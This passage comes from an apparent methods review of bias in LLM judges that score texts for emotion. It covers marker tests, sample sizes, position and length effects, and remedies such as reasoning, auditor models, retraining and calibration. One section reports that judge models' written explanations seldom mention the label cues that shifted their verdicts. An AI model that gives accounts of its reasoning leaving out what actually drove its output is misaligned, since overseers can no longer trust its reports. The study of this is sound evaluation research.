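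The test also needs a baseline from repeated runs on unedited texts. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a rubric but kept the descriptions, so that the best answers got the lowest number. It counted a judge as biased only if the judge's agreement with its own earlier scores fell by more than 0.02 beyond the difference between two identical runs. GPT-4o mini, one of REGARD's judges, had the largest drop of any judge on three benchmarks. A marker test could include a second run in which 1 means calm and 0 means intense. If the excess disappeared, the marker might have been raising the number rather than the perceived intensity.

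### How many texts the test needs

Each pair of plain and marked texts gives one estimate of the excess. The number of pairs needed depends on how much those estimates vary and on the smallest excess worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) at the 5% significance level, it is approximately

number of pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ smallest excess)².

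If the excess has a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs, detecting an average excess of 0.05 takes about 126 pairs (7.84 × 16).

| Smallest excess to detect | Pairs needed if the standard deviation is 0.2 | If it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 784 | 1,764 |
| 0.05 | 126 | 283 |
| 0.10 | 32 | 71 |
| 0.15 | 14 | 32 |

A standard deviation of 0.2 is realistic but slightly optimistic. If raters disagreed about arousal as much as REGARD's did, and three people rated each version, their disagreement alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.17. This again assumes that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25. Variation in the judge's scores and real differences between stories would add to that disagreement. A pilot with 20 or 30 pairs would give a better estimate.

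With three ratings per version, 126 pairs require 756 ratings, fewer than the 900 that Chetvergov and colleagues collected. The crossed design needs only 63 stories, because each provides one weak pair and one strong pair. But detecting a 0.05 difference in the excess between weak and strong content would take about four times as many stories.

A test that finds no significant excess doesn't show that the judge is unbiased, since the test may have been too small. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of demographic bias in decisions such as hiring, therefore reports the smallest effect it could reliably detect and specifies in advance which differences would be too small to matter, such as 0.09 rating points. In a marker test with 126 pairs, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.035, so an estimated excess of 0.01 would be good evidence that the true excess is below 0.05. With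 only 15 pairs, the same estimate would be almost uninformative.

Researchers should run the analysis separately for each judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) estimated how much each of ten judges favoured its own selections and found large differences between them. An average over judges can hide one judge's large bias, or suggest that all the judges are biased when only one is.

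### Length, order and altered meaning

A marker usually makes a text longer, so a change in score may reflect the added length. Norman and colleagues found very little length bias in their 21 judges, but they used only one pairwise rubric. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the judge gave much higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (sentence length and engagement had a correlation of −0.70 across 120 stories). Adding "She made an enormous contribution to her field" to a sentence lengthens it, which could lower the score and hide part of the marker's effect.

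The simplest control is a third version with a neutral phrase of the same length. For the drainage papers, it might begin "She worked at an institute near her home town". If the neutral phrase raises the arousal score as much as the marker does, importance isn't the cause.

The order of the answers is mainly a problem in pairwise judging, and repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal it. Norman and colleagues found two judges with a test–retest reliability above 0.95 and a severe preference for one position. These judges gave nearly the same verdicts each time partly because they kept favoring the answer in that position.

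Swapping the order of two answers separates the effect of wording from the effect of position, because only a preference for the same text in both orders can reflect wording. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested judges on 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner every time, but it chose the same position in both orders for 58 pairs and the same text for only two. Qwen2.5-14B picked a winner almost as often, and it preferred the same text in both orders for 27 pairs.

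Pointwise scoring avoids this problem if each text gets its own request. But human raters still see texts one after another, and a calm text may seem calmer after a harrowing one, so each rater should get the texts in a different random order.

The edit may also change what the text conveys, as "with the town in deep crisis" does. To reduce this problem, both versions could state that the town can't pay its staff, but only one would call this a deep crisis. The marker would then add little new information.

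People should read the edited texts even when a program produces them. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test in Turkish and English that used false answers written by language models. A length setting accidentally cut some of them to a few words. These faulty texts produced a large, statistically robust difference of 32 points between the languages. Reading a few of the answers would have exposed the mistake, which a bigger sample would not have done.

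### The judge's own beliefs

A judge may also score a text higher because the text agrees with what the model learned in training. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* by having 15 models rate how persuasive arguments were. One argument, which consisted only of the statement that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19, scored 1 out of 7. It scored 6 when "can" was changed to "cannot". Human raters gave both versions a 1 because neither offers any evidence.

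Across the models, agreement with a claim raised its average score by up to 3.4 points. For GPT-4o mini, the increase on harmful claims was 1.57 points, or about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is as large as REGARD's error on Lotfi Zadeh, although the first figure is for persuasiveness and the second is for arousal.

A true statement may be more persuasive than a dangerous falsehood, so part of this gap could be reasonable. To remove truth from the comparison, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Soriel Anvik, and trained a model on 1,002 documents that praised him. The model's score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6. Training on critical documents instead raised its scores for insults. The model had no independent facts about Anvik, so the training must have caused the changes.

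Scores for praise rose by about 1.2 points on average, much less than the five points in the most striking examples. The model also went through the praising documents 40 times, which probably produced a stronger association than a judge has with most real people. But the experiment shows that what a model has learned about a target can change its scores for texts about that target. This is a rival explanation for all three of REGARD's errors.

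A paired edit, which compares the same text with and without the marker, removes much of this problem. If a judge scores anything about Tajik politics in 1992 as powerless, that association lowers both versions' scores equally and cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if the marker is a claim that fits what the judge has learned about the subject. For example, "enormous contribution" fits what a model has learned about Zadeh, whereas the model has learned nothing about an invented soil scientist.

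Researchers could run the test with invented targets, then repeat it with famous ones. If an excess appeared with both, the wording would be the likely cause. If it appeared only with famous targets, agreement with the claim would be the more likely cause.

### Why asking the judge is not enough

It would take much less work to have the judge explain its score and check whether the explanation mentions the marker. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether such explanations are reliable. Six judges compared pairs of answers in which each answer had an invented label. In one condition, the labels dated one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. The team then swapped the labels and left everything else the same.

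The table shows how much more often a judge chose the first answer when that answer had the newer date, and how often the judge's explanation mentioned the dates. Each figure comes from 100 pairs of answers.

| Judge | Shift, factual answers (points) | Explanations that mention the date | Shift, creative writing (points) | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
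| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on creative writing, at 71 points, and never mentioned the dates. Labels that attributed answers to a human, an expert or a language model had smaller effects, such as 6 points for GPT-4o on factual answers. These source labels came up in at most 2% of explanations.

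The output format could explain the missing acknowledgements without any deliberate concealment. It placed a short reason after the verdict, so the model was justifying a choice it had already written, and a short reason has room for only one or two factors. Anyone who relied on the explanations would still have missed most of the effect.

Gemma and Qwen show that a cue can change the verdict even when the explanation mentions it. Zahraei and colleagues found something similar in the models' reasoning about bare assertions that had scored 5 or more. In 88% of these cases, the model gave a high score even though its reasoning mentioned that the argument had no evidence.

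Explanations of emotion scores also don't show how much a phrase changed the score. If a judge quotes "enormous contribution" as evidence of high arousal, the phrase could have added 0.02 or 0.20, and people might quote the same phrase to justify a sensible rating. Removing the phrase and scoring the text again is the only way to measure its effect.

### Finding markers that nobody has listed

The crossed design can test only markers that someone has thought of. *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search for biases by having a language model propose them. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), Koo, Jung and colleagues at Yonsei University and Microsoft start from human judgments instead.

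Their method, HUB-J, has two stages. The first searches cases where a judge disagreed with people for features that could explain the disagreement. The second takes cases where the judge and people agreed, edits the answers to add one of those features, and counts how often the judge's choice reverses. Chetvergov and colleagues did something like the first stage but not the second, so they found suspicious features without testing them in this way.

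EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) gives the main figures. The team drew on 1,830 cases in which the human raters were unanimous and the judge disagreed with them. The average reversal rates for five features were:

| Feature added to the answer | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
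| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

In the article's breakdown, 28.6% is the rate for lists alone, and the rates for all five features average 16%, although the article's summary gives 28.6% as that average. Professional tone, the feature closest to diplomatic phrasing, has about half the rate of lists.

These rates measure only how the judge responded. A comprehensive list can make an answer more useful, so people might have changed some of their choices too. The rates come from pairwise judging, so they can't be converted into points on an emotion scale.

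The same two stages would work with REGARD's existing data. Researchers could start with answers on which the three raters agreed closely but the judge gave a very different score, which would exclude cases where the gap comes mostly from noisy ratings. They could then list the wording those answers share and add it to answers the judge had scored accurately. If the judge's scores moved away from new human ratings of the edited answers, the wording would be a cause of error.

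### Inputs with nothing to find

A judge comparing two identical texts should declare a tie. Usami and colleagues call a preference for either text "dark current", after the faint signal a camera sensor produces in complete darkness. An early version of their paper proposed reporting this preference in a "judge datasheet", along with measurements such as how well the judge detects real differences.

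That early version gave Llama-3.1-8B a dark current of 0.667, meaning it chose a winner in 80 of 120 comparisons. The latest version shows that this figure was misleading, because all 80 errors came from pairs that were empty or contained only spaces. On 40 pairs of ordinary identical texts, the model declared a tie every time. A judge's behaviour on blank inputs may therefore reveal a fault in how the system handles missing text, but little about how it handles normal prose.

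The team then gave two Qwen models 102 new pairs of identical answers under each of two prompts. One of the models was a compressed version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, REGARD's other judge. Neither model ever preferred one copy to the other. But a judge that always declares a tie would also pass this test, so Usami and colleagues checked whether the models could pick the better of two different answers.

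| Judge | Better answer chosen, neutral prompt | Better answer chosen, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (compressed) | 87.3% | 79.4% |

With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B still made no errors on identical texts but missed about four in ten real differences. Inputs with no difference to detect are useful only alongside inputs with a clear difference, such as the strong and weak stories in the crossed design.

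For pointwise emotion scores, the equivalent would be a text with no emotional content, such as a bus timetable. The judge should give it an arousal near 0 and a valence near 0.5. A second version could add importance words, for example by calling the 8:15 service "historic". If the arousal score jumped and people's ratings didn't, that would be an easy early warning, though a text this odd can't show how the judge handles normal writing.

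Nonsense is another useful control. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) amplified individual features inside language models to make the models write with a particular emotion, and five LLM judges chose which of 12 emotions each text expressed. As a control, the researchers also amplified features picked without regard to emotion. One of these made the model write incoherently, and most of the judges labelled six of the seven resulting texts "confusion".

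Without that control, Presa and de Oliveira could have concluded that they had found a feature for confusion. The judges had to pick one of the 12 emotions, and confusion was the nearest. A scoring prompt should therefore let the judge mark a text as unscorable. REGARD's judge contract partly does this by including warnings about quality, but a warning doesn't help if the analysis still uses the accompanying score.

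### What authors should report

A marker test applies only to the judge and prompt tested. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that scores can change when a new model replaces the judge, even if the texts stay the same. Readers therefore need to know exactly which judge produced a score and how.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, list 45 questions for authors who use LLM judges. The questions fall into five groups, or cards:

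| Card | What it asks for, among other things |
|---|---|
| Context | The task, the source of the texts, the intended audience and the known risks |
| Evaluation criteria | What the score is supposed to measure, how the authors defined and validated it, and what the definition misses |
| Prototyping | Which models and prompts the authors tried, and whether the test set included hard cases |
| Pipeline | The model version and access date, the full prompt and the way the final score is computed |
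| Evaluation | Evidence that the scores are valid, results that aren't just averages, and the harm that wrong scores could do |

Stating clearly what the score measures would help settle disputes such as the one over the Tajik elections. How the score is computed affects whether small marker effects are visible. On the pipeline card, authors who use a proprietary model also report whether they offer an open alternative, which matters when a company retires the model.

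None of the 45 questions is specifically about wording, so an author could answer them all without testing any markers. Authors who run a marker test should also publish the edited texts, the average judge and human scores for each of the four versions, the number of ratings behind each average, and the standard deviation of the excess.

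## What reduces the effect of markers on scores

Researchers have tried to make judges less sensitive to wording by changing the prompt, the judging procedure, the judge's training or the finished scores. REGARD used a fixed rubric and a second judge, both common precautions, and still had large errors. A good remedy would bring the excess marker effect close to zero, so that wording moves the judge's scores only as far as it moves people's. Most tests have measured something easier, such as how often the judge picks the better of two answers. A few involved emotion labels, but none of the tests described here measured whether a remedy reduces a marker effect on valence, arousal or dominance.

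### A better prompt

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies, one of them just a plain prompt, on five judges. The judges chose the better of two chatbot answers or declared a tie. The strategy that worked best on ordinary answers combines three techniques:

- **Rubric.** The judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning.
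- **Step-by-step analysis.** The judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.
- **Position swap.** The judge sees the pair in both orders, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts differ.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. In the LLMBar pairs, one answer is clearly better, but the other has superficially appealing features.

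| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined strategy | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

Claude's gain of 11.5 points is the largest on MT-Bench. But LLMBar is closer to the problem of misleading markers, and there the combined strategy made three of the five judges worse. Soumik attributes this to the position swap, which turns a correct verdict into a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes after the swap. Step-by-step analysis without the swap didn't lower any judge's agreement on LLMBar, and it raised Claude's from 74% to 87%.

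Soumik also measured bias towards an answer's position, length and formatting, and towards the judge's own model family. None of these concerns tone. Formatting is the closest to a surface marker, because the test compared the same content in plain prose and in Markdown with headings and bullet points. Between the plain prompt and the combined strategy, Claude's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for Markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73 on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing Markdown. Better agreement therefore doesn't show that a judge has stopped responding to surface features.

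Step-by-step analysis alone reduced the preference for Markdown, to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some preference may be reasonable, since formatting can make a text easier to read. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the judges chose it 73–97% of the time on the same pairs, so most of their preference goes beyond the human one.

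Reasoning before the score is the only part of this strategy left to test for emotion scoring. Swapping the order of texts doesn't apply when a judge scores one text at a time, and REGARD's judges already had a rubric.

### More reasoning

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the same small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which isolates the effect of reasoning in a way that comparing different models can't. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation.

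Reasoning also made the model's verdicts more consistent when the team added a biasing feature.

| Feature | Consistency without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Irrelevant detail about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |

These features don't include tone. Even with reasoning, the longer answers caused inconsistent verdicts in about a sixth of cases. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, remained below 50% accuracy on the hardest conversations with or without reasoning.

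Safety judgments were an exception: the 4-billion-parameter model was right 84.2% of the time with a basic prompt, 87.7% with reasoning and 95.3% with a detailed rubric. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because safety evaluation depends on specific rules about what counts as a good refusal. Emotion scores also depend on rules, such as whether stock praise counts as emotional charge. If REGARD's judges and raters used different definitions, a sentence defining emotional charge might help more than extra reasoning.

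Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning made GPT-4o mini better at identifying surface and implied feelings. This is a useful improvement in reading the content, but it doesn't show that the model gave less weight to the wording.

Reasoning can also hide a small marker effect without removing it. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that a judge puts most of its probability on one number when it reasons before scoring. A phrase that would have shifted the average from 6.0 to 6.2 may then leave the score at 6 in most runs. Anyone testing this remedy should therefore average several scores for each text.

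### Evidence before the score

A judge may settle on a verdict because of the wording and then write reasons to fit it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference that tries to prevent this by separating the evidence from the verdict:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each text, and quotes the passages that support them. It may not give a score or a verdict yet.
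2. The procedure locks the notes, so the judge can't revise them or add new evidence.
3. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes.
4. The scores determine the verdict, and the judge must justify it from the notes.

The team tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries. In one experiment, they reworded one summary to sound more confident without changing its facts. In another, they padded one summary with redundant text. The table shows how much each edit increased the percentage of verdicts favouring the edited summary. Its last column comes from a separate test with equivalent summaries and no added cue.

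| Procedure | Increase after confident rewording | Increase after padding | Ties between equivalent summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11 points | 4–11 points | Almost none |
| Criteria in the prompt, no locked notes | 8–14 points | 9–14 points | 71–84% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0–2 points | 0–2 points | 82–94% |

Listing the criteria without locking the notes was worse than asking for a direct verdict. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency gave the judges a reason to reward an assertive tone. A rubric can therefore increase a marker's effect if one of its criteria is easy to confuse with the marker.

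The locked notes nearly eliminated the effect, but the judge declared a tie in about nine out of ten cases, which left few verdicts that markers could change. A tie is the correct verdict for equivalent summaries, so a judge that had become reluctant to choose would score just as well. Usami and colleagues found this reluctance in one judge when they used a strict prompt. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so small differences between models may be noise.

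An emotion judge can't declare a tie, but it could use the same steps. For dominance, it might first note who acts, who is prevented from acting and what results, then score the target from those notes. The instructions would have to separate reported events from the words that characterise them. Otherwise, the judge might quote "deep crisis" as evidence that a deputy mayor lacks power, and locking the note would preserve the mistake.

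### A second model as auditor

A different model can also check the judge's work. In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), one model answers a question and writes out its reasoning. A second model, whose prompt doesn't mention bias, receives the question, the reasoning and the answer, then gives the final answer.

The first model was Qwen2.5-72B, and the questions came from mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. The team added one of four misleading cues to each question: a claim that most people chose a certain option, a claim that experts recommend it, an irrelevant remark about it, or the user's own preference for it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

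| Model that gives the final answer | Majority | Experts | Irrelevant remark | User's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no auditor | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o as auditor | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 as auditor | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 as auditor | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 87.5% | 82.0% | 97.0% | 88.0% |

The best auditor depends on the cue, and a poor auditor can produce much worse results than no auditor. On questions with a majority cue, Kimi answered 87.5% correctly by itself but only 40% when it first read Qwen's reasoning. A model's own resistance to a bias is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will correct another model.

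Wang and colleagues then chose an auditor for each cue using half of the data and tested the choices on the other half. The average accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% with no auditor. But Kimi alone averages 88.6% over the four cues in the full data, so auditing makes more sense for someone who can't replace the original judge, which is the situation Wang and colleagues had in mind.

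The best auditor also changed with the task. GLM-5 was best at correcting the influence of the user's preference on factual questions. When the models had to choose between two answers that people had ranked, GPT-4o was the better auditor, with an accuracy of 53.0% compared with 47.5%, but GPT-4o alone reached 58.5%.

Applying this to emotion scores would require human ratings for each kind of marker, since the best auditor for importance markers might be bad at auditing crisis framing. Someone would also have to know which marker a text contains before choosing the auditor. And if both models make the same error, as the judges in several earlier experiments often did, the audit won't detect it.

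### Training the judge

Prompts and auditors leave the judge itself unchanged. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, instead retrained judges to ignore misleading features. They also built a test called JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 kinds of bias. Three of them concern tone or apparent authority:

- **Sentiment.** The worse answer sounds positive, for instance by calling a false claim "wonderful and exciting".
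- **Assertiveness.** The worse answer contains phrases such as "undoubtedly".
- **Authority.** The worse answer cites a source that seems authoritative.

For each of these features, a language model rewrote both answers in a pair, adding the feature to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. A stronger model discarded pairs if the rewriting had changed which answer was better. Two people then checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97.

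The table shows the percentage of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

| Judge, before any retraining | Sentiment | Assertiveness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.5% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.3% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3% | 23.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.3% | 35.3% | 28.2% |

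Most of these judges were more sensitive to assertive wording than to sentiment. The stronger judges' rates are low but may still overstate the bias, because they count only changes from right to wrong. Across all 12 biases, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of 93 correct verdicts out of 4,504. This suggests that much of the change was instability rather than a consistent preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo's changes were far more one-sided, with 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right.

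Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps judges resist bias. But Kimi K2, which they don't name as a reasoning model, had almost the same overall rate as o4-mini (12.4% and 12.3%). The controlled comparison by Jayarao and colleagues is better evidence for that conclusion.

The retraining had four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote additional wrong answers that displayed a biasing feature prominently.
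2. GPT-4o checked that the original good answer was still better, and the team discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed.
3. The judge learned from a small set of judgments with reasoning, also by GPT-4o.
4. Reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for choosing the better answer and penalized it for using the wrong output format.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over all the biases, were as follows:

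| Version of the judge | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on biased pairs | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Same retraining without the biased examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Full retraining | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

Zhou and colleagues report the results after retraining only as averages over all the biases, so the gain for sentiment, assertiveness or authority alone is unclear. Training on ordinary judging tasks accounts for about 6 points of the 16-point drop in the last column, and training on the biased examples accounts for the other 10.

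The accuracy figures suggest that the retraining went too far. Before retraining, the biasing features made the judge less accurate, as expected. After retraining, the judge was 5 points more accurate with those features than without them. A judge that ignored the features would be about equally accurate with or without them. This one may have learned that an assertive or cheerful answer is probably the bad one, which is true in both the added training examples and the test. The rewriting could also have made some of the worse answers easier to spot, but the judge was less accurate on the rewritten pairs before retraining.

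Distinguishing these explanations would require test pairs in which the *better* answer has the marker. If accuracy fell on those pairs, the judge would have switched from rewarding the marker to penalizing it. In emotion scoring, the same overcorrection would lower a moving text's arousal score because it contained importance words.

Adding more biased examples also lowered agreement with people on RMB, a general test of judging. Agreement was 61.6% when the training data contained no biased examples and 53.2% when they made up half of it.

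### Correcting the finished scores

Adjusting the judge's scores afterwards, using a sample of human ratings, takes fewer resources than changing the judge. Inoshita and colleagues tested three such methods on emotion labels in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. For each of 2,000 Reddit comments, they had the share of people and the share of model runs that chose each emotion. They fitted each correction on four-fifths of the comments and tested it on the rest, rotating until every comment had been used for testing.

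- **Temperature scaling** uses one number to make all the model's distributions flatter or sharper.
- **Bias correction** subtracts the model's average excess for each emotion. If a model chooses disapproval 18 points too often on average, the method takes 18 points off disapproval for every comment and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.
- **Isotonic regression** learns a curve for each emotion that converts the model's share into the typical human share. The curve can bend but can never go down, so a higher share from the model never becomes a lower corrected one.

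The table shows the average distance between the model's distribution and the human one, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

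Isotonic regression reduced the distance by 12–14% for three models, though only 62–64% of the comments improved. Isotonic regression and bias correction both made Qwen's scores worse. Qwen had little average bias on most emotions, so there was less to correct. Even the best corrected result is far from the 0.299 of a much smaller model trained on the same kind of data.

Inoshita and colleagues didn't apply these corrections to their VAD scores. Qwen's VAD scores varied only about half as much as people's, and isotonic regression might fix that by spreading them out. But it couldn't fix an error that affects only texts with a marker, because it gives texts with equal scores the same corrected score. For example, if the judge gave a plain text and a marked one an arousal score of 0.50, but people gave the plain text 0.50 and the marked one 0.25, correcting the marked text's score would make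 the plain text's score wrong.

| Text | Judge | People | Judge minus average offset | Judge minus separate offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| With importance marker | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The judge's scores are 0.125 too high on average. Subtracting that amount from both scores brings the average error to zero, but it leaves the marked text 0.125 too high and makes the plain text 0.125 too low, so the mean absolute error stays at 0.125. Isotonic regression fails for the same reason. It uses only the judge's score, which is the same for both texts, so it must give both the same corrected score.

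A separate offset for marked texts fixes both problems. To estimate it, researchers would have people rate a random sample of texts with and without the marker, then calculate the judge's average error in each group. They would subtract that error from the judge's scores for the remaining texts in the group and check the results against human ratings they had held back. This would also remove the false gap between the two hypothetical models that differed only in how often they used importance markers.

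REGARD's ratings might be enough for common markers. Its average error on arousal implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 if the errors follow a bell curve. The 95% margin of error for the offset would then be about 0.02 with 180 marked answers, but about 0.07 with only 15, which is too wide to correct a small effect.

### Corrections for many groups at once

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) extends the separate offset to many groups, including some that nobody has named. Its method, CallM, corrects a pairwise judge's confidence that people will prefer the first answer.

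A judge's confidence can be right on average and wrong for particular groups of pairs. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in the first answer in each of 200 pairs. In 100 of them the first answer is much longer, and people prefer it 65 times. In the other 100 they prefer it 95 times. People therefore prefer the first answer in 160 of the 200 pairs, or 80%, but the judge is overconfident when that answer is much longer and underconfident in the other pairs. CallM aims for *multicalibration*, which requires confidence to match people's choices within each group and at each level of confidence.

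The method works as follows:

1. The judge compares two answers and states its confidence in the first.
2. A language model converts each answer into an embedding. CallM takes the difference between the two embeddings, compresses it and adds the judge's confidence.
3. An algorithm called MCGrad compares this information with people's choices. It searches for kinds of pairs where the confidence is consistently too high or too low, and learns to correct them.
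4. CallM applies the corrections to new pairs, without changing the judge.

If researchers name a group, for example by marking every pair in which only the first answer has an importance marker, the paper proves a limit on the bias that remains:

remaining bias ≤ α × τ ÷ *p*

The remaining bias is the group's largest average gap between confidence and people's choices at any confidence level. Here α is the calibration error that the procedure still allows, τ reflects the chance variation expected in the group, and *p* is the share of all pairs that are both in the group and at that confidence level. The formula uses the confidence level that gives the highest limit.

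The division by *p* makes the guarantee weak for rare groups. With an α of 0.01 and five equally common levels of confidence, the remaining gap can be at most 0.05 for a group that makes up a quarter of all pairs, but up to 0.25 for a group that makes up 1% of pairs.

When nobody names the group, the limit also depends on the embeddings. The limit stays low if they capture either the group's membership or the pattern of the judge's errors. If they miss both, bias can remain even after the method has corrected everything it can detect. An embedding might represent a text's subject well but not whether the text contains the phrase "enormous contribution", so naming the marker would be safer than relying on the algorithm to find it.

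A further proof shows that corrections are certain to improve accuracy if, on the verdicts they change, the new confidence is far enough from 50% to outweigh the remaining calibration error.

In tests on five datasets of human preferences, CallM reduced the typical calibration error by 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for length and 46% for the judge's own model family. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. Naming the groups reduced the error for length by about another third. The gains were largest on the biggest datasets. On one small dataset, two methods designed for position did better than CallM until the researchers named the position groups.

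The paper leaves pointwise scores to future work, so the guarantees don't cover emotion ratings on a scale. CallM also corrects an average error without identifying its cause. If texts with importance markers are mostly about famous scientists, CallM may learn a correction for famous scientists. That correction would work for similar texts but could fail on an audit of restaurants. A separate offset has the same weakness.

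### When a remedy removes too much

Subtracting a fixed offset from the scores of marked texts works only if the marker causes about the same error every time. In the invented test with the soil scientist, the error varied. The judge gave the marked version with weak content 0.50, where people gave 0.30, but its 0.75 for the strong version, on the scientist's deathbed, matched people's score. Subtracting the average error of 0.10 would halve the error on the weak version but make the strong version's score 0.10 too low. A model that used importance words mainly for moving events would then appear calmer than it is.

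Telling a model to disregard tone would also be a mistake when scoring arousal, because people convey emotion partly through tone. Soumik recommends either giving all answers the same formatting or telling judges to disregard formatting, which is sensible when they are judging whether an answer is correct. Rewriting every text in neutral language before scoring can remove emotion too. Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays changed both the wording and the emotion of their posts, and people noticed the loss.

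The crossed design described earlier can detect this kind of damage. In the soil scientist example, a successful remedy would bring the judge close to the human figures. The effect of markers on weak content would fall from 0.20 to about 0.05, and the effect of the deathbed on a plain text would rise from 0.35 to about 0.45. A remedy that brought the two effects to 0 and 0.15 would eliminate the marker effect, but mostly by making the judge unresponsive to emotion.
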